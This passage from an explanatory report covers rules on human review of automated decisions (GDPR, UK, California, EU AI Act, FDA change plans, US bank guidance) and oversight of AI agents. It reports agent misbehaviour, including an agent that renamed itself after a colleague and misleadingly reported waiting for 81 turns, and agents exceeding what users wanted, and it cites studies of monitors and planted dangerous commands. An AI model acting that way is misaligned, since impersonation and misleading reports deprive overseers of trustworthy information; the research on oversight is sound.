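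The UK regulator's guidance on AI, which predates the new Act, gives more detail. It says reviewers should actively check a recommendation, weigh other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The guidance is similar to the EU guidelines, and neither is binding.

The bigger change is that UK firms may now make most significant decisions automatically without needing one of the three EU exceptions. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

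California defines human involvement more exactly. Regulations under its consumer privacy law cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A process escapes this definition only if the human reviewer

1. knows how to interpret the output and use it in the decision,
2. reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information,
3. has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

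The second condition is the hardest to meet. A reviewer who sees only the model's recommendation fails it, however senior or well trained. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet the duties on automated decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. People will have the right to be notified, to get an explanation and, with exceptions, to opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The privacy law exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial rules, which limits its effect on lending.

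California is stricter with health insurers. Since January 2025, state law has barred software from refusing or reducing care as medically unnecessary, whatever its confidence score. Only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional may do so, after considering the patient's own circumstances.

### Is it enough to review only low-confidence cases?

Suppose a lender's model handles 10,000 applications. It decides the 8,000 it is confident about, approving 6,500 and refusing 1,500, and sends the other 2,000 to reviewers. The GDPR, the UK rules and the Californian rules apply the test of human involvement to each decision, so the 8,000 count as automated even though people review the rest.

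| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Position of the 8,000 unreviewed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding | Unlawful unless a contract, a law or consent allows them |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Allowed if people can oversee the system effectively |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Binding | Mostly allowed, with information and a right to human intervention |
| California, automated decisions | Compulsory from 1 January 2027 | Allowed with notice and, in most cases, an opt-out or a human appeal |

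Reviewing only low-confidence cases does not by itself satisfy any of these rules, but a lender can make it part of a lawful process under all of them. In the EU, the lender first needs an exception for the 8,000. To use the contract exception, it must show that it has to decide automatically, which may be difficult if it already employs reviewers. The Commission's proposal would remove this difficulty.

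Article 14 requires that people be able to notice unexpected behaviour, but it doesn't require them to review each of the 8,000. Overseers who see only low-confidence cases won't see the errors the model makes with high confidence. A random audit of unreviewed cases is an obvious way to find those errors, although the article doesn't mention one.

The lender could route cases by outcome as well as confidence. If it reviews all 1,500 confident refusals, the workload rises from 2,000 cases to 3,500, and a person looks at every application before it is refused. The 6,500 automatic approvals still fall under Article 22, because a loan contract has legal effects, but people who got the loan they asked for have little reason to complain.

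For the cases that people do review, all of these rules set conditions on the reviewer's competence, authority and information. None requires the lender to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, so a team could meet every condition and still miss half of the errors sent to it.

### Learning systems under the AI Act

The AI Act permits high-risk systems to keep learning after release. Two of its provisions deal directly with systems that do, and they take effect on the same postponed dates as Article 14.

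Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. They must also address any remaining loops with suitable measures. A lender that trains its model on the model's own unreviewed decisions could reasonably respond by excluding those decisions from training or having people label a random sample of them. The article does not prescribe a method or limit how large the remaining effect may be.

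Before a developer may sell or use a high-risk system, it must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes do not count as substantial if the developer fixed them in advance, assessed them in the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

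Suppose the developer of a credit model documents a plan to retrain it every month on the latest two years of loans, using the same inputs. Under the plan, a new version will go live only if it ranks borrowers at least as well as the last one and keeps differences in wrongful refusals between groups within a stated limit. A version that meets these terms can go live without a new assessment. Article 43(4) does not require sign-off, so the model can be self-learning. If the developer adds data from applicants' phones, the plan no longer covers the change, and the developer has to check whether the system still complies. Changing the model's purpose would require a new assessment in any case.

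For credit scoring and most other listed uses, developers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. No outside body has to review the retraining plan before the model starts to change, so a developer could write a plan that sets only loose limits on those changes. Authorities can inspect the documentation later, and the developer has to monitor the system throughout its life. The regulation that postponed the rules requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

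If a firm buys a high-risk system and its retraining amounts to a substantial modification, the Act treats the firm as the developer, with all of a developer's duties. A bank that fits a vendor's credit model to its own customers should therefore check whether the vendor's plan covers that retraining.

It's also unclear whether retraining ends the exemption for older systems. Under the postponing regulation, a significant change to a system's design ends the exemption, and according to the AI Act's preamble, such a change is equivalent to a substantial modification. Routine retraining by an unchanged method would then probably leave the exemption in place. But a system that never went through a conformity assessment has no changes fixed in advance under Article 43(4), so its owner can't be sure until the Commission or a court addresses the point.

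### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed scheme for approving updates in advance. A December 2022 law allows the maker of a medical device to submit a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA finalised its non-binding guidance for AI software two years later. The process has six steps.

1. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, each specific enough to test, and includes the list in its application to sell the device.
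2. For each change it writes a protocol that covers the new data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and the way it will install the update and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorises the device, it authorises the plan too.
5. The manufacturer retrains the model and runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, it can go out without another application. If it fails, it stays back.
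6. The manufacturer records the change and monitors how the device performs. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

One FDA example is software that monitors the heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen of intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on more patients to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies. Suppose, with invented figures, that the current version catches 90% of emergencies and 40% of its alarms are false. The plan could require a new version to catch at least 90% of emergencies in patients it has not seen, with fewer than 40% of its alarms false. A version that catches 91% with 30% false alarms could be released under the plan, but one that catches 88% with 15% false alarms could not, because it misses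 too many emergencies.

If the retrained model turns out to also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't add that claim under the same plan. The device would then do something the FDA has not assessed, and doctors would use it differently.

Testing changes one at a time can miss faults that arise when the changes are combined, as with OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. Step 3 addresses this by making manufacturers consider how their changes interact, although they may still misjudge the effects.

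Under a change control plan, the FDA doesn't check each version, but the manufacturer may still have to. US quality rules for devices require manufacturers to review and approve design changes before making them. The guidance also allows updates that software installs automatically, if the plan explains how the manufacturer will control them. The scheme shows that a regulator will accept a tested procedure in place of its own repeated approval for narrow changes with measurable limits, but it doesn't settle the dispute over sign-off.

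A firm outside medicine can copy most of these steps, but usually no independent body like the FDA will review its plan. The firm's internal auditors could review it if they have the expertise and the power to reject it.

### US banking guidance since April 2026

US banks have had guidance on model risk since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7. It recommended that banks review each model at least once a year and validate material changes. Validation means checking whether a model performs as expected and what its limits are.

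On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It no longer calls for an annual review, and how often and how thoroughly a bank validates a model now depends on factors such as the model's purpose and how often and how much it changes.

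Validation generally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the bank should tell the relevant people about the model's limits and add controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. In the invoice example, a bank could use this route to put a corrected model into service quickly after the April renumbering of accounts.

SR 26-2 addresses model changes mainly through monitoring. A bank should check whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. If results stray too far from expectations, it should consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. The guidance doesn't say that each retrained version needs its own validation or a person's approval. A bank that retrains a credit model every month could validate the retraining procedure once and monitor the results, or it could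 validate every version. It could defend either choice based on the risk involved.

SR 26-2 also keeps the principle of "effective challenge", which means that objective experts should examine a model critically and have the competence, independence and standing in the organisation to bring about changes. This describes a useful approver better than most definitions of human review do, because it includes the power to get changes made. The same principles apply to vendor models. A bank should validate and monitor them even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret, and should document and evaluate any adjustments it makes to fit a model to its own business.

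The guidance in SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and it states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. A footnote adds that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank can therefore depart from the guidance, but it risks supervisory action if it ignores a model that is causing large losses.

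The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", as well as simple arithmetic and fixed rules. If a bank ran Gosmar and Zenezini's invoice pipeline, SR 26-2 could cover the image classifier that identifies the supplier. It would not cover the rules that check the sums or the large language model that reads the amounts, even though that model's errors are the hardest to predict.

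The OCC withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day. It also said that the agencies planned to issue a request for information, which creates no rules, about banks' use of AI, including the kinds that SR 26-2 leaves out.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, accepts that the old guidance suited language models poorly but objects to removing it without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors these systems. Press reports support that prediction. By June, examiners were already asking banks about human oversight of AI in lending and other higher-risk work, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial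 companies*. By October, they also wanted to know whether people remained involved in key decisions, according to Reuters sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed people, and the regulators declined to comment or did not respond.

### What OCC examiners may ask about generative AI

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November, when its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners who assess how banks use AI in ordinary business. The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the term comes from a recent executive order.

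The framework distinguishes a person who approves an output before it takes effect from one who watches the system and can step in. Which arrangement suits a task depends on factors including the possible harm, whether the bank can reverse the result, and the volume of work. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that examiners may look at whether reviewers have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. "Practical ability" goes further than the Californian definition, because a reviewer with full authority and a complete file may still have too many cases to review in the time available.

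The framework recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if new model versions, new instructions or a vendor's modifications change its behaviour. A rule that applied only to retraining would not cover the rewritten instructions in Gosmar and Zenezini's pipeline.

Under the OCC's framework, a bank "may document" what a system is for, which data it can use and when a person has to review its work after a material change, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The word "may" is typical of the framework, which creates no requirements. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it and intends to keep revising it. The framework covers only banks the OCC supervises.

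Binding law still applies to the decisions themselves. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain the right to ask for them. The rule is the same whether the decision came from a clerk, a fixed model or a self-learning one. If a model is retrained overnight, the same applicant may be refused for a different reason the next day, so the lender has to know which version was used for each decision and be able to reconstruct the reasons for it.

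## What changes when the automated system is an AI agent?

Suppose the invoice firm replaces its pipeline with an AI agent, which chooses its own steps. The agent takes about 20 actions to handle each invoice. It opens the email, reads the PDF, looks up the supplier, finds the purchase order, writes to the supplier if something is missing, books the cost and sends the payment. A confidence score on the invoice total doesn't show whether the agent picked the right supplier or sent a sensible email.

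Most of the evidence on agents comes from programming, where firms use them most. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering made up nearly half of almost a million actions sampled from its customers' agents. Finance, sales and customer service each made up a few percent at most. These figures count actions by one developer's customers, so they don't show what share of firms use agents. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the share of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, with signs of agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026. Findings from programming apply only partly to accounting, because a programmer can run code to see whether it works, but a clerk can't try out a payment.

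### How errors add up over many steps

If an agent takes 20 steps, gets each one right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of completing them all correctly. Of 10,000 invoices, about 1,820 would contain at least one error, compared with 500 in the original example. To reduce that to 500, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.74% of the time.

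*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate how long a run can be. If each step has reliability p, an agent has probability s of completing about ln(s)/ln(p) steps without error. It has an even chance of completing 69 steps without error at 99% reliability per step, and 693 at 99.9%. In programming, one user instruction leads to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. At 99% reliability per step, an agent would complete ten actions without error 90% of the time, but 100 actions only 37% of the time.

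Real steps are not independent, because some invoices are harder than others and one mistake can lead to the next. As long as each step is still right in 99% of all runs, the share of flawless runs must be between 80%, if no run contains more than one error, and 99%, if all the errors fall in the same runs. For example, if the agent never errs on the easiest 80% of invoices and gets each step right 95% of the time on the rest, it still averages 99% per step, but about 87% of runs are flawless.

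The larger danger is that steps become less reliable as a run gets longer. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell over a long run even when every earlier answer in the record was correct. If reliability falls evenly from 99% at the first step to 97% at the twentieth, only about 67% of runs are free of errors. A vendor that measures only single steps will therefore overstate how well its agent handles whole invoices. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline, not an established law. It describes runs that either go well or go badly off course.

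According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the falling failure rate that led some analysts to conclude the opposite, that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. In the example with 80% easy invoices, the chance of a first error falls from 1% at the first step to about 0.4% at the twentieth, only because most of the hard invoices have already gone wrong. A firm can distinguish between the two explanations by running the same invoices several times.

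An agent can make an error and still complete its task if it corrects the error in time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents correct themselves in time. A language model read the records, and it placed the fault within one step of a human label in only 59% of the runs that had one.

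Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Because the agent really was waiting, a high confidence score on any of those reports would have been justified, but it would not have revealed the failure.

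### Three places for human approval

A firm can have people approve every action, approve only the costly or irreversible ones, or check the work after the run. The table compares these options for 10,000 invoices with 20 actions each, assuming a reviewer takes five seconds to approve an ordinary action and 45 seconds to check a payment or a finished run.

| Place of review | Reviews a month | Time | What a reviewer can prevent |
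|---|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 200,000 | 278 hours | Any action that looks wrong by itself |
| Before each payment | 10,000 | 125 hours | A wrong payment |
| After the run | 10,000 | 125 hours | A repeat of the same error |

Approving every action takes more than twice as long as checking every payment, and five seconds per action isn't long enough for the reviewer to open the purchase order. The reviewer also sees only one action at a time, so a request to open a supplier's record looks harmless even if it is the wrong supplier.

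Requiring approval before irreversible actions focuses reviewers' time where mistakes do the most harm. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share would be higher in an accounts department, where one payment in every 20 actions would already make it 5%. The firm could reduce the work further by reviewing only large payments and payments to new accounts. Whoever approves a payment should see how the agent chose the supplier and the purchase order, because the error may have occurred many steps earlier.

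Checking runs after they finish takes little work if the firm checks only a sample, but it comes too late to stop a payment. Programmers often avoid this problem by letting an agent work on a copy of the code and checking the finished change before it enters the product. A firm could likewise have the agent draft payments for a person to release, but people may skip this check. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, a tracker of public projects, found that 44.3% of 230 agent-written changes accepted in May and early June 2026 had no human reviewer on GitHub. Some of the programmers who ran the agents may have read the code themselves, which the tracker would not record.

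People can also review an agent's plan before it starts. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take particular actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This may be because people have firmer views on what to do than on how to do it. In Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions. The higher rejection rate doesn't prove that plan review catches more errors, since users can reject a sound plan as a matter of taste.

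### What approval rates leave out

Claude Code's users approve about 97% of its requests for permission. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Many users also stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

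Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, and someone who approves every action has less reason to interrupt. The product also asked for permission by default at the time, which steered new users towards approval.

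None of these figures measures the share of harmful requests that users catch. If one request in 100 is harmful, users who reject 3% of requests may have stopped all the harmful ones or none of them. Interruptions are just as hard to interpret. In about 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

In a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. An automatic check, which uses a model to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect from automation bias and a long run of harmless requests.

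The size of the gap calls for caution. Anthropic published the study when it made the automatic check the default for most of its customers, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work. The check also did worse on real cases in the earlier post, where it missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

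OpenAI has published similar figures for Codex, its programming agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within limits set in advance and needed no approval. A separate AI agent reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask a person. These figures show how much less often people have to respond, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

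### Permission limits and undo

A permission limit works regardless of how confident the model is, so it is valuable where confidence scores are unreliable. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a sandbox, a technical boundary that sets where the agent can write, whether it can reach the network and which files stay protected. In its default mode, Codex can read files, edit them in a chosen folder and run commands within that boundary. It must ask before doing anything else.

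A firm that can't estimate how likely an agent's action is to be correct can still limit the cost of an error. The invoice firm could let its agent read the supplier register but not change it. It could also restrict the agent to paying accounts already in the register, up to a total of $5,000 a day. The agent could still pay the wrong supplier, but the firm would lose no more than $5,000 a day.

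Approving an action also isn't worthwhile if an undo function lets people reverse mistakes with almost no effort. Similarly, Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can inspect or reverse each edit. Most commands and any changes outside the project still go through the check.

Limits that are too tight can lead users to bypass them. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users, frustrated by constant approval requests, gave Codex full access. Others gave standing permission for every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program. A firm can reduce this temptation by automatically allowing only the routine requests that people always approve.

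Undo also has limits. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated the mistake. The researchers based these judgements on the records and did not rerun the agents.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't recover money it has already paid, and the agent may pay again. Payment software commonly prevents duplicates by giving each request an identifier and rejecting repeats, but an agent may word the second request differently, so that it doesn't match the first. The firm could instead build the identifier from the supplier and invoice number, which stay the same however the agent words the request. It could also hold all payments until the end of the day so that someone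 can cancel a wrong one before the money leaves.

### When an agent's notes change its behaviour

An agent can change its behaviour without retraining if it keeps notes between tasks. Suppose a clerk corrects the account on one invoice for a roof repair, and the agent writes itself a note to book all repairs to that account. It then books lift and plumbing repairs there too. The model is still the one the firm approved, so there is no new version to test or sign off. An agent that rewrites its own standing instructions causes the same problem.

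This isn't self-learning as defined earlier, because the model doesn't update, but the arguments for and against it are the same. After the April renumbering of accounts, a single note could correct every later invoice within minutes, while a retrained model might take a week to approve. A wrong note would affect later invoices just as quickly, and the firm can't rely on confidence scores to flag the errors, since the agent is following its instructions correctly.

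Sinha and colleagues tested how an agent's own record affects its later work within a single task. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

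The result suggests that uncorrected mistakes in an agent's notes could cause further mistakes, at least in models that answer without reasoning first. It doesn't show how often agents write bad notes, or whether the benefit of good notes outweighs the harm from bad ones. The task was also much simpler than invoice processing, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. A firm can test its own agent by giving it the same checked invoices with and without its notes and comparing the errors.

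A firm can include notes and instructions in its sign-off by treating them as part of the version. Sarker proposes recording the versions of the model, its instructions, the firm's policy and the workflow with each decision. If the record also lists the notes the agent used, the firm can find every invoice that a bad note affected. Banks have to work out such controls largely for themselves because the US guidance on model risk excludes agents.

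The firm could also control what the agent may store. Wang and colleagues judged that tracking the source of each stored fact was the most direct safeguard in 20 of the 95 failed runs, more than any other measure, though they did not test it in practice. For the repair note, the source would be one clerk's correction of one invoice, which is weak support for a rule about all repairs. The agent could save facts about a single invoice without review but submit any general rule to a person before saving it. If it proposes ten rules a day and each takes two minutes to check, the reviews would take about seven hours a month, far less than approving the 200,000 actions that the rules might influence.
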